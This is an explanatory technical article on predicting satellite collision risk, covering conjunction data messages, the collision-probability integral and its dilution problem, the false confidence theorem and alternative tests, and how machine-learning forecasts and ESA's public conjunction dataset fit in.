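# Calibrated uncertainty and interpretability in machine-learning predictions of satellite collision risk

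## How close approaches are predicted and acted on

Satellite collision avoidance means predicting when a spacecraft will pass close to another object in orbit, estimating how likely they are to collide, and moving the spacecraft if the risk is too high. The other object may be a working satellite, a dead one or a piece of debris. A predicted close approach is called a *conjunction*, and the moment when the two objects are expected to be closest is the *time of closest approach* (TCA). Very few conjunctions would end in a collision, so much of the work is deciding which warnings need no action.

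NASA (2026) divides the work into three stages in its handbook of best practices for spacecraft operators. *Screening* searches a catalogue of tracked objects for conjunctions. *Risk assessment* estimates how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do. *Mitigation* is any action the operator then takes to reduce the risk, usually a small change of orbit. The US military screens satellites against its own catalogue for free, but it leaves risk assessment to the operators or their contractors. For NASA's uncrewed spacecraft, the Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) programme assesses the risk.

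### From tracking to a warning message

In a hypothetical case, a fragment of debris will cross the path of a satellite in low Earth orbit in a week. The US Space Surveillance Network tracks the fragment with radars and telescopes. Most of these sensors are also used for other work, so each receives a prioritised list of objects and is used to try to observe those within its reach. Bad weather, poor viewing geometry or an equipment fault can prevent a new observation of the fragment.

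*Orbit determination* turns the observations into an estimated state, meaning a position and a velocity at one instant. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, write the measurements as $M = h(x) + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the true state, $h$ gives the readings that perfect sensors would return for that state, and $\varepsilon$ is the sensors' random error. Analysts look for the state that fits the readings best, with more weight on the more precise sensors. The same calculation yields the *covariance*, the matrix that describes the size, shape and orientation of the error to expect in the estimate:

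$$\Sigma = (H^{T} S^{-1} H)^{-1}$$

$S$ is the covariance of the sensor errors, and $H$ describes how strongly each reading responds to a small change in the state. More readings, or more accurate ones, make $\Sigma$ smaller. The position part of $\Sigma$ defines an ellipsoid around the estimated position, which is longer in the directions where the error is likely to be larger. The two objects in a conjunction often have very different ellipsoids. *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) shows a well-tracked NASA satellite with small error ellipses and, above it, a piece of debris whose ellipses extend past the edge of the picture.

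The formula for $\Sigma$ includes only sensor error, but the warning concerns a moment up to a week away. Software therefore has to *propagate* both the state and the covariance forward to TCA, and other errors arise in the process. Below about 1,000 km, the main source of these errors is atmospheric drag. Drag depends on the density of the upper atmosphere, which depends on solar activity. Some of that activity takes place on a part of the Sun that has not yet rotated into view, according to NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024). A tumbling object also adds error because the area it presents to the air keeps changing. The US military enlarges the covariance to allow for both effects. It bases the density correction on curves that analysts fitted to past differences between predicted and actual densities, and the area correction on each object's own drag history.

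Screening software then moves a volume, usually an ellipsoid, along the satellite's predicted path and flags every object that enters it. The volume often extends well beyond the distance at which a collision is a risk. This produces many warnings, but it also shows the operator what else is nearby, which helps if the satellite has to move. The military runs these screenings one to three times a day. NASA advises operators in low orbit to submit seven days of their own predicted path, including planned manoeuvres, because catalogues cannot include future engine burns.

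For each conjunction, the operator receives a *conjunction data message* (CDM). The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Spec 001 v2.1 CDM* (2026) describes the CDM as the final product of screening, with enough information to assess the risk and design a manoeuvre. The specification was written for the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which the US Department of Commerce is developing. The Office of Space Commerce's *Listening Session for TraCSS CDM Data Fields* lists the main contents: the identity of both objects, TCA, the miss distance, the relative position and velocity, both states at TCA, a covariance, and a collision probability. The CDM is an international format and has been included since June 2013 in the *Blue Books*, the recommended standards of the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS).

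### The collision probability

The risk assessment has to reduce two estimated positions and their covariances to a measure an operator can act on, usually the *collision probability* (Pc). The most common form of Pc comes from work that Foster and Estes did for the Space Shuttle programme and published in 1992.

The probability of collision depends only on relative quantities. Subtracting one object's position from the other's gives the miss vector, whose length is the miss distance. If the two objects' position errors are independent, their covariances add. To combine the objects' sizes, analysts enclose each object in a sphere, then replace the two spheres with one whose radius is the sum of theirs. This sum is the *hard-body radius*, and any pass with a true miss distance below it counts as a collision. Operators know the size of their own satellite but usually have to guess the size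 of the debris. *Recommended Methods for Setting Mission Conjunction Analysis Hard Body Radii* warns that the generic, generous radii in common use can be inaccurate enough to change a manoeuvre decision.

Two satellites usually pass each other at more than 10 km per second, so the encounter ends before either path has bent noticeably. Relative to the fragment, the combined sphere sweeps out a straight tube, which NASA's appendix likens to a soda straw. The fragment's position along the length of the tube has no bearing on whether it lies inside, so that direction drops out of the problem. What remains is a flat surface perpendicular to the relative velocity, the *conjunction plane*. On this plane the tube becomes a circle and the combined covariance becomes an ellipse. With the axes turned to line up with the ellipse,

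$$P_c = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_1\sigma_2}\iint_{y_1^2+y_2^2\le R^2}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(y_1-m_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{(y_2-m_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right)\right]dy_1\,dy_2$$

where $R$ is the hard-body radius, $(m_1, m_2)$ is the estimated miss vector in the plane, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the error along the two axes. The integral adds up the probability that the true miss vector lies inside the circle. CDMs from the US military often give the integral over the square around the circle, which is quicker to compute and somewhat too high (by about 27% when the circle is small compared with the ellipse). Anyone who trains a model on the reported values should know which one they have.

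When the circle is small, the density hardly varies across it. Vega, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Maneuver Planning for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, use this to avoid the integral altogether, and their condition amounts to

$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_1^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{m_2^2}{\sigma_2^2}\right)\right]$$

Doubling the hard-body radius thus roughly quadruples Pc. The approximation also makes it easy to put numbers on the invented fragment. Let $R$ be 10 m. Five days before TCA the standard deviations are 1,000 m and 100 m, and the estimated miss is 500 m along the long axis and 100 m along the short one. Pc comes to about 2.7 in 10,000. Three days later, new tracking has cut the standard deviations to 200 m and 50 m. If the estimated miss is now 700 m and 50 m, Pc has dropped to about 7 in a million. If it is 200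 m and 50 m, Pc has climbed to about 18 in 10,000. Both outcomes are compatible with the earlier message. (Larger errors do not always mean a larger Pc: with the original standard deviations ten times as big it would be only 5 in a million, an effect with the name *probability dilution*.)

The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that position errors are Gaussian, velocity errors are negligible, and the two objects' errors are independent. Independence can fail when the same mistaken density forecast affects both objects. The calculation also assumes a single, isolated encounter, short enough that the relative path is straight and the covariance constant throughout. Budoni, Thorn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Collision Avoidance NorthStar’s Solution for Safe and Efficient Satellite Operations*, cite a sufficient condition for this, which is that the path deviates from a straight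 line by at most 2 m over a distance of 8 to 25 km. Morris and colleagues point out a less visible assumption, that every miss vector is equally likely before any tracking data come in. For that reason, they doubt that Pc can serve as a long-run frequency of collisions.

The two-dimensional calculation can underestimate Pc even when the relative speed is high. NASA's appendix describes a conjunction at about 13 km per second in which one object was near the lowest point of a very elongated orbit, where its path curved tightly. A fuller calculation gave a Pc fifteen times as high as the two-dimensional one, with almost all the risk falling eight seconds or more before TCA. In another case, the objects passed each other at about 3 m per second, and the two-dimensional value was too low by a factor of 330. When objects meet repeatedly, assessing each encounter separately can miss their combined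 risk. One pair of satellites met four times in about five hours, each time with a Pc below 1 in 10,000, but the upper limit on their combined risk passed that level at the third meeting.

The measured failure rate of the two-dimensional shortcut depends on the sample. NASA compared the shortcut with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible positions at random and counts the collisions, for 63,603 isolated conjunctions from 2017 to 2019, and found a statistically significant disagreement in about 1% of them. Budoni and colleagues compared it with a three-dimensional method that also integrates over time, and found strong differences in 5.6% of 80,453 conjunctions and 5.3% of 1.73 million. These results do not contradict NASA's, because NASA's sample excluded drawn-out encounters, where the shortcut is weakest, and the studies measured disagreement differently. Simulating every conjunction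 would avoid the problem but take too much computation, since estimating a Pc of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million samples. NASA and NorthStar both take the sensible approach of testing whether the shortcut's assumptions hold and using a slower method when they do not.

### A week of messages and a decision

For satellites in low orbit, the first CDM arrives at most about seven days before TCA, because drag makes longer forecasts too inaccurate to use. New CDMs can follow three times a day, which would allow about twenty per event, but in practice there are far fewer. In *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*, Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith put the average below seven for most high-risk events and mention a subset of closer approaches with fewer than four.

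A collision warning can also disappear and then return. Mashiku and colleagues describe a satellite whose operator received a warning on day 2 and saw the risk disappear by day 3. A burst of solar activity on day 5 then changed the predicted orbits, and the same conjunction reappeared with one day left to plan a manoeuvre. Another satellite in the same period had only several hours' notice. CARA calls conjunctions that first appear within eight hours of TCA "late notice events", and space weather is usually the cause.

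The operator must decide whether to manoeuvre by the *manoeuvre commitment point*, the latest time at which a manoeuvre can still be carried out before TCA. This point varies with the spacecraft and its ground team. Morris and colleagues assume one day before TCA in their analysis, while Mashiku and colleagues give a range from a couple of days to several hours. The widely accepted rule, which NASA also recommends, is to manoeuvre if Pc at that point exceeds 1 in 10,000 (1E-04), though operators can set a stricter threshold. The manoeuvre should reduce Pc to about 3 in a million without raising Pc for any other conjunction above the threshold.

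An early manoeuvre can be small, because a slight change of speed builds up into a large displacement over several days. But in most events the risk falls before TCA as new tracking shrinks the covariances, so an operator who waits often doesn't need to manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre is still needed, it will be larger and more disruptive. NASA's handbook gives no formula for choosing when to manoeuvre and notes that staffing often determines the choice.

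The decision to manoeuvre depends on more than the Pc threshold. If a fragment has too little recent tracking data, the CDM may be unfit as a basis for action, whatever its Pc. If the other object is a working satellite, the two operators have to agree on who moves. Sometimes an operator has two Pc values for the same close approach, one from NASA and one from the Department of Defense. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, attributes the difference to different input data and considers neither value wrong.

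### Where a learned model can enter

Unlike the Pc calculation, whose form comes from geometry and an assumed distribution of errors, a learned model gets its parameters from past examples. Such a model could be useful at several points in the chain.

At the screening stage, existing software already discards pairs of objects that cannot come close, and a learned filter might do this faster. A mistake here is serious because a wrongly discarded pair produces no CDM, so nobody can notice the error later. Mistakes matter less in triage, where the CDMs already exist and the model ranks them, or sorts them into safe and unsafe, so that analysts look at the worrying ones first.

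Forecasting goes further by using the messages so far to predict what later ones will contain, such as the miss distance, the covariance or Pc at the commitment point. For the invented fragment, the model would estimate at day five which of the two branches the event will take. This use bears most directly on the operator's decision, because the value of waiting depends on what those later messages will contain. A model can also estimate covariances by learning from past prediction errors how wrong a propagated orbit tends to be. The military's density correction is a modest version of the same idea.

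CARA has tried clustering, neural networks and other methods on more than 450,000 CDMs from 2015 to 2018, and ended with reservations about using them operationally. None of these uses requires replacing the Pc integral. A learned covariance is an input to the integral, and a forecast of Pc estimates what the integral will give later. If the covariances in the CDMs are too small, a model can forecast the next reported Pc almost perfectly and still mislead the operator about the danger of a collision, because it has learned to reproduce the error.

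### Uncertainty, calibration, coverage and interpretability

Any forecast of this kind has two types of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance variation, which a better model would not remove. For example, a radar that measures the same fragment repeatedly under the same conditions will return slightly different ranges. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, a model trained on thousands of fast crossings in low orbit and hardly any slow encounters in geostationary orbit has little basis for forecasting the latter. The border between the two types depends on the information available to the model. Swings in atmospheric density are effectively random for a model that receives only CDMs, but become partly predictable once it also receives solar data.

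*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 1,000 conjunctions a 5% chance of ending with a Pc above 1 in 10,000, about 50 of them should end that way. *Coverage*, the corresponding idea for intervals and sets, is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the stated range. If a model issues 90% intervals for the miss distance in the final CDM, nine in ten of those distances should fall inside their intervals over many events.

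*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produced a particular output. An operator might see that the forecast risk rose because the latest tracking halved the fragment's position error while the estimated miss distance barely changed. An analyst can check this explanation against the CDM. Mashiku and colleagues regard such explanations as a requirement for operational use, because the people who decide to manoeuvre a spacecraft must be able to test the model's output against their established procedures.

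## Choosing what the model predicts and what its probability means

A model that learns from past conjunctions needs a recorded outcome for each one, but collisions are far too rare to serve as the outcome it learns to predict. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, studied 76,225 conjunctions from NASA's records, none of which was a recorded collision. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, add that once an operator has moved a satellite, nobody can find out whether it would have been hit. Most models therefore learn to predict a substitute, usually the Pc computed from the last CDM before TCA.

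### Five possible targets

The final Pc is a natural choice because operators act on Pc, but it is awkward to fit. Elkantassi and colleagues kept only the message closest to 12 hours before TCA for each event. The median Pc was about $10^{-193}$, 90% of events had a Pc below $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and the largest value was about 0.35. A model fitted to the raw values could do well by predicting zero every time. Taking the logarithm helps, but the difference between $10^{-193}$ and $10^{-30}$, which doesn't matter to operators, is then larger than the difference between $10^{-30}$ and 1. Model builders can deal with this by setting a floor and treating every smaller value as equal to it.

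A high-risk label reduces the target to whether the final Pc exceeded a threshold. The model then outputs a probability that an operator can read directly. However, the label depends on choices unrelated to the encounter. Of the 76,225 events, 318 had a Pc above 1 in 10,000 when calculated with a hard-body radius suited to each mission, and 503 did with a standard radius of 20 m. With the mission-specific radius and a different approximation to the Pc integral, the count was 268. The label also puts a Pc just below the threshold in the same class as a Pc of zero.

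Miss distance needs neither a radius nor a threshold. Analysts relied on it before Pc existed, but Hejduk and Snow recall that it worked poorly because the same distance can be safe with good tracking and dangerous with poor tracking. The distance in a CDM is also an estimate, and Elkantassi and colleagues point out that random error makes it longer, on average, than the true distance. If two objects are heading for a direct hit and the standard deviations in the conjunction plane are 1,000 m and 100 m, the root-mean-square estimated miss distance is about 1,005 m.

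Another option is to predict the whole of the next CDM. Every pair of consecutive messages then provides a training example, and an analyst can compute Pc from the predicted contents for any radius. But the operator wants a prediction for the commitment point, which may be several messages away, and errors build up when each prediction becomes the input to the next. The predicted numbers must also be consistent with each other. For example, the covariance must not imply a negative variance.

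The last candidate, the covariance at TCA, can mean two things. One is the covariance that a later CDM will report, which depends largely on future tracking and drag. The other is the size of the actual position errors, and covariance realism is the question of whether reported covariances match them. A forecast of the reported covariance shows whether a collision could be detected at all from the later Pc, but not where the objects will pass. The probability of detection makes this use of the forecast precise.

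### Calibration to the last message

A model trained to predict the final Pc can be calibrated only as a forecast of a later calculation. If that calculation gives the wrong risk of collision, comparing the model's predictions with later CDMs will not reveal the error.

Even a large archive can't show whether Pc matches the frequency of collisions. The average Pc in the NASA data, with mission-specific radii, was 1.8 in 100,000. Multiplying this by the number of events gives about 1.4 expected collisions. If every Pc were right and nobody manoeuvred, an archive of this size would have about a one in four chance of containing no collisions. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence about Pc, and any manoeuvres in the last 12 hours weaken it further.

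### The prior behind Pc

Morris and colleagues trace the doubt about Pc to the meaning of the covariance. Orbit determination yields a covariance that describes how the *estimates* would scatter around the true state if the sensors could repeat the same observations many times. Pc requires the reverse, the distribution of the *true* miss vector given one estimate. Bayes' theorem connects them. With $y$ for the true miss vector in the conjunction plane and $\hat y$ for the estimate,

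$$p(y\mid\hat y)=\frac{p(\hat y\mid y)\,p(y)}{\int p(\hat y\mid y')\,p(y')\,dy'}$$

The factor $p(y)$ is the *prior*, the distribution of true miss vectors before any tracking data come in. If the prior is the same everywhere, it cancels. A Gaussian has the same value when $y$ and $\hat y$ swap places, so the result is a Gaussian centred on the estimate, which is the density inside the Pc integral. Morris and colleagues credit Elkantassi and Davison with making the assumption of a uniform prior explicit in 2022.

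A constant prior over an infinite plane isn't a true probability distribution, because its total is infinite. It also places infinitely more weight outside the hard-body circle than inside it, which amounts to assuming in advance that the objects will certainly miss. Cutting the prior off at some large distance solves the mathematical problem and barely changes Pc, but the choice of distance is arbitrary. More fundamentally, an analyst who knows of no reason to favour one miss vector over another can't conclude from this that all miss vectors occur equally often. Statisticians describe several priors as uninformative, and each would give a different Pc.

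A physical argument supports the uniform prior, at least for debris. If fragments crossed the conjunction plane as gas molecules cross a small window, their true crossing points near the satellite would be evenly spread, and a uniform prior over that area would match real frequencies. The argument is weaker for working satellites, because their operators steer them away from each other.

Analysts could instead estimate the prior from past conjunctions. Morris and colleagues tried this with data from the Hubble Space Telescope, using a gamma distribution for the miss distance. The fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their implementation. The main difficulty, which would remain even with a better fit, is that most of the data come from wide misses, while the collision risk depends on the shape of the distribution within a few metres of zero.

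Morris and colleagues also compared Pc with a debris flux model, which treats debris like a gas and estimates how often a satellite should be hit. They combined the Pc values of many conjunctions into the probability of at least one collision, $1-\prod_i(1-P_{c,i})$. For the weather satellite NOAA 20, the result for 2021 to 2024 was about the same as the flux model's, but for ICESat-2, which flies lower, it was much higher. They had expected any error in Pc to make it too low, because the uniform prior gives a collision almost no weight. They conclude that at least one of the two methods is inaccurate as a measure of frequency, although the flux model's orbits only approximated those of the real satellites.

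### Probability dilution

Pc can be low for two opposite reasons. When the standard deviation is the same in every direction, $\sigma$, and the estimated miss distance is $d$, the small-circle approximation becomes

$$P_c\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For a fixed $d$, Pc is largest at $\sigma=d/\sqrt2$, where it equals $R^2/(e\,d^2)$. If $R$ is 10 m and $d$ is 500 m, Pc is about 2 in 100 million at $\sigma$ = 100 m, because the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will miss. Pc peaks at about 1.5 in 10,000 when $\sigma$ is 354 m, then falls to about 5 in a million when $\sigma$ is 3,000 m. This fall is called *probability dilution*, and it happens because the possible positions cover so much space that hardly any of them lie inside the circle.

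Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this with two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows that the cars are at opposite ends can be sure that they aren't side by side. Someone who knows only that both are in the car park would also bet that they aren't side by side, but better information could easily prove that wrong. Many conjunctions are diluted a week before TCA. Pc then tends to rise to a peak as tracking improves before it falls, so a model should not treat every early rise as a sign of danger.

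Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution would make sense if the uncertainty were in the motion itself. If two satellites were on course to collide and one of them, while tumbling, fired its thruster in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. Poor tracking data don't make a collision less likely, because they change only the estimate of the satellites' courses.

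### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues' theorem concerns any method that turns data $x$ into a probability density over a fixed but unknown quantity $\theta$. It assumes that the density has a finite maximum for almost all data that could arise. Let $\mathrm{Bel}_x(A)$ be the probability that the method assigns to the statement "$\theta$ lies in the set $A$". Then for every true value $\theta$, and for any $\alpha$ and $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does *not* contain $\theta$ and for which

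$$\Pr_{X\mid\theta}\left(\mathrm{Bel}_X(A)\ge 1-\alpha\right)\ge p$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, there is always a false statement that the method assigns at least 99% probability in at least 99% of repeated experiments.

The proof uses a height $\eta$ such that the density's peak is no higher than $\eta$ with probability at least $p$. Let $B$ be a region around the true value with volume $\alpha/\eta$. Whenever the peak is no higher than $\eta$, the density assigns probability at most $\alpha$ to $B$, and therefore at least $1-\alpha$ to the false statement that the true value lies outside $B$.

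The theorem guarantees only that *some* false statement is likely to be assigned a high probability. As Carmichael and Williams (2018) note in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, the proof builds a neighbourhood around the true value, and in many problems a region that small is of no interest. In conjunction assessment, however, the region of interest is that small. If a collision is coming, the true miss vector lies inside the hard-body circle, and "the satellites will miss" is the false statement. When the position uncertainty is ten times the hard-body radius, the calculated probability of a miss is at least 99.5%, regardless of the tracking data. Balch and colleagues consider ratios above ten normal.

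A well-calibrated Pc can still produce false confidence. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conjunctions with a Pc of 1 in 10,000 end in a collision. Pc is then perfectly calibrated for that group, yet each of those collisions had been assigned a 99.99% probability of being a miss. An operator needs to know how often collisions follow a given Pc (calibration) and which Pc values precede a collision (false confidence).

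### Replies to the theorem

Some statisticians objected that the theorem covers too much. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) replied in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, and the debate continued over whether the theorem applies to confidence distributions, which statisticians construct so that their intervals have the right coverage. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that it does not apply in the satellite problem, because the confidence distribution for the miss distance can have a point mass at exactly zero. A point mass has no finite density, so the theorem's assumption fails, and even a tiny region around zero keeps a substantial probability. This is a good defence of confidence distributions, but it does not help Pc, because a uniform prior produces a density without a point mass.

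NASA's analysts defend Pc on practical grounds. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low, diluted Pc is no evidence of safety, but argue that it is no evidence of danger either, and that an operator should manoeuvre only when the data give a positive reason to. Manoeuvres interrupt the mission and carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster. Poor tracking also makes it hard to design a manoeuvre that is certain to reduce the collision risk.

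Their other main argument is about debris too small to track. They estimate that there are about 500,000 fragments of at least 1 cm, but the catalogue contains only about 22,000 objects, so roughly 95% of the objects that could destroy a satellite never produce a warning. Operators accept that risk when they launch, so Hejduk and colleagues see no reason to treat an ambiguous warning about a tracked object more strictly. This argument is weaker than the practical one, because operators can still reduce the smaller risk from tracked objects, though whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes.

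Hejduk and Snow measured how often dilution might change a decision, using CDMs from October 2018 to December 2023. They counted events in which Pc was below 1 in 10,000 but would have risen above it if the covariance had shrunk to the size that maximizes Pc, with the estimated miss unchanged. For satellites at 600 to 800 km, with a commitment point one day before TCA, there were about 1.1 such events per spacecraft per year, the same as the number with a Pc above the threshold. At 350 to 500 km there were about 3.5, compared with 7.8 above the threshold. Operators could probably handle this many diluted events as special cases. But the estimated miss usually changes when new tracking arrives, so these counts don't show how many real collisions would have a Pc below the threshold.

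### The probability of detection

That question can be answered without a prior. In 2020, Sweetser and colleagues proposed assuming a direct hit and calculating how often Pc would exceed the manoeuvre threshold. This frequency is called the *probability of detection*, $P_d$.

If the true miss vector is zero, the estimated miss $(m_1,m_2)$ varies around zero with covariance $D$ in the conjunction plane. Its squared distance from zero, measured in standard deviations, is

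$$t=\frac{m_1^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{m_2^2}{\sigma_2^2}$$

Since $\sqrt{|D|}=\sigma_1\sigma_2$, the small-circle approximation to Pc is

$$P_c\approx\frac{R^2}{2\sqrt{|D|}}\,e^{-t/2}$$

Pc therefore exceeds the threshold $T$ when $e^{-t/2}$ is greater than $2T\sqrt{|D|}/R^2$. For a direct hit, $t$ has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which makes $e^{-t/2}$ equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability that it exceeds a given level is one minus that level, so

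$$P_d\approx\max\left(1-\frac{2T\sqrt{|D|}}{R^2},\;0\right)$$

$P_d$ does not depend on the estimated miss distance. Let $R$ be 10 m and $T$ be 0.0001. With standard deviations of 100 m and 1,000 m, as for the invented fragment five days before TCA, $\sqrt{|D|}$ is 100,000 m² and $P_d$ is 0.8. With 100 m and 4,000 m, $P_d$ is 0.2, so Pc would fail to flag four out of five direct hits. Once the product of the standard deviations reaches 500,000 m², $P_d$ is zero.

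Balch and colleagues had reached similar results by simulation, using the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 that NASA's CARA programme then applied to high-risk events. When the uncertainty was ten times the hard-body radius, Pc exceeded the threshold in 91.2% of head-on collisions. At twenty times the radius it did so in 64.8%, and above about 34 times it never did. The formula gives the same figures.

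Morris and colleagues averaged $P_d$ over the covariances and radii in three missions' CDMs from 2021 to 2024, using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a commitment point one day before TCA. They compared the averages with a more common measure of success, the share of the combined Pc that manoeuvres would remove.

| Mission | Average $P_d$ | Share of combined Pc removed |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.71 | 0.91 |
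| FGRST (Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| NOAA 20 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

For Terra, manoeuvres would prevent an estimated nine in ten collisions by the usual measure, but about seven in ten by the probability of detection. For FGRST, the standard rule would miss most collisions with tracked objects. These figures assume that every manoeuvre works and that the covariances describe the real errors. If reported covariances are too small, the true probability of detection will generally be lower.

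$P_d$ can also be used to estimate how much collision avoidance reduces a satellite's lifetime collision risk. In Hejduk and Snow's example, a flux model gives a lifetime risk of 4 in 10,000 from objects large enough to track. If $P_d$ averages 0.9, a tenth of that risk remains, or 4 in 100,000.

### Testing the hypothesis of a collision

The probability of detection varies between satellites because a fixed Pc threshold is easier to reach when tracking is good. An alternative is to fix the share of collisions detected. The analyst starts from the hypothesis that the objects will collide and manoeuvres unless the data contradict it strongly enough. In the version that Morris and colleagues describe, the hypothesis is a direct hit, and the test computes how often a direct hit would produce an estimated miss at least as far from zero, in standard deviations, as the observed one:

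$$p_{\text{obs}}=e^{-t/2}$$

The operator manoeuvres unless $p_{\text{obs}}$ is below a threshold $\alpha$. For a direct hit, $p_{\text{obs}}$ falls below $\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, so the probability of detection is $1-\alpha$ for every satellite, however poor the tracking. Pc is approximately $p_{\text{obs}}$ multiplied by $R^2/(2\sqrt{|D|})$, and this factor causes dilution.

The guarantee can require a manoeuvre that turns out to be unnecessary, as in the branch of the invented fragment example where the risk faded. Two days before TCA, the estimated miss had components of 700 m and 50 m, with standard deviations of 200 m and 50 m respectively. Pc was about 7 in a million, far below the usual threshold, but $p_{\text{obs}}$ was about 0.0013. With $\alpha$ set at 0.0001, the operator would have to manoeuvre because $p_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $\alpha$.

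Preliminary work by CARA suggests that using $p_{\text{obs}}$ with a threshold of 0.0001 would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Morris and colleagues think that even a threshold of 0.01 would be too demanding for many operators. They also note that a threshold of 0.1 or higher could match or exceed the share of collisions that Pc detects, since 0.1 corresponds to a detection rate of 90%. The factor of eight doesn't come from a fair comparison, which would set both methods to detect the same share of collisions and then count manoeuvres.

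Balch and colleagues propose a related rule, which is to draw an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and manoeuvre if the two overlap. An ellipsoid of four standard deviations contains the true position 99.9% of the time, and with ellipsoids of that size the rule would miss at most 0.23% of collisions. This rule also triggers many alarms. Hejduk and Snow tested a simplified version with three standard deviations in the conjunction plane, one day before TCA. Satellites at 600 to 800 km would have had about 78 alarms each per year, compared with 1.1 under the Pc rule.

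### Inference on the miss distance

Elkantassi and colleagues treat the true miss distance as the unknown quantity. For each candidate distance $\psi$, they find the point on the circle of radius $\psi$ that best fits the estimated miss. The gap between that point and the estimate, in standard deviations, is $r(\psi)$, which is positive if the estimate lies outside the circle. Distances with a small gap are compatible with the data and form a confidence interval. An operator could then see a range of plausible miss distances. When tracking is poor, this range would be wide, whereas Pc would only be low.

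Setting $\psi$ to the hard-body radius gives a test of collision, with $p_{\text{obs}}=\Phi(-r(R))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the paper's formal statement, the hypothesis under test is a miss, but in its results a high $p_{\text{obs}}$ is interpreted as consistent with a collision. Elkantassi and colleagues prove that Pc cannot exceed $p_{\text{obs}}$, because the hard-body circle fits inside a half-plane that touches it at the best-fitting point, and the probability of that half-plane is $p_{\text{obs}}$.

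In the NASA data, Pc reached 1 in 10,000 in 315 of the events compared, and $p_{\text{obs}}$ reached the same level in 11,576, including all 315. That is about 37 times as many alarms, far more than CARA's factor of eight, although the samples differ and an alarm need not lead to a manoeuvre. Raising the $p_{\text{obs}}$ threshold to 0.1 reduced the number of alarms to 5,246 but excluded 79 of the 315 events. Nobody can tell whether excluding them was a mistake, because none of the events was a known collision.

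Better tracking would greatly reduce the number of alarms the test raises. When Elkantassi and colleagues divided every covariance by 100, which makes the standard deviations ten times smaller, the number of alarms at the 0.0001 threshold fell from 11,576 to 1,791. They also cite simulations in which $p_{\text{obs}}$ separated collisions from misses better than Pc did. Half of the simulated cases were collisions, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face in practice.

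These alternatives affect the choice of target. From a forecast of the miss vector and its covariance at the commitment point, an analyst can compute Pc, $p_{\text{obs}}$ and $P_d$ for any radius and threshold. A model trained only on the high-risk label can't tell whether Pc will be low because the objects are well separated or because tracking is poor. With a 10 m radius and standard deviations whose product exceeds 500,000 m², Pc can't reach 1 in 10,000, however small the predicted miss distance. The model could label all such events "low risk" and always agree with the final CDM, yet miss any collisions among them.

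## Preparing the data and setting a baseline

A model needs an archive of past CDMs to learn from. Few operators publish theirs, because the messages contain sensitive details about satellites. Much of the research therefore uses data that the European Space Agency (ESA) released in October 2019 for a public competition. In *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Pinto, Metz and colleagues (2020) trained a Bayesian recurrent network on this archive, which they described as the only public CDM dataset.

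### The ESA dataset and competition

The archive holds 199,082 CDMs from 15,321 events that ESA's Space Debris Office handled between 2015 and 2019, according to *Spacecraft collision avoidance challenge* (Uriot, Izzo and colleagues, 2022). Each message contains 103 values, and an event has 13 messages on average. Before the release, ESA removed encounters within a constellation, faulty entries, and events whose Pc could not have exceeded $10^{-15}$ even with the covariance scaled to maximize it.

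ESA anonymised the data by replacing dates with the time remaining to TCA, absolute positions and velocities with relative ones, and mission names with numbers. Merz and Martinez Heras (2021) call the result "only mildly anonymised" in *Workshop on Collision Avoidance Challenge Results*. After the competition, ESA published the raw data and the previously private test answers in its *Collision Avoidance Challenge dataset* (2021).

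Participants had to predict the Pc in an event's last CDM from the messages received at least two days before TCA. The cut-off follows ESA's routine. According to ESA's *Collision Avoidance Challenge* (2019), control teams usually start to consider a manoeuvre two days before TCA and make the final decision one day before.

The competition defined a high-risk event as one with a final Pc of at least $10^{-6}$. Operators move satellites at much higher values, with ESA's missions in low orbit using thresholds between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, but the organisers chose the lower value to have more examples. In the whole archive, 515 events ended at or above $10^{-6}$, 131 at or above $10^{-5}$, and only 30 at or above $10^{-4}$, while 9,505 ended at or below $10^{-30}$.

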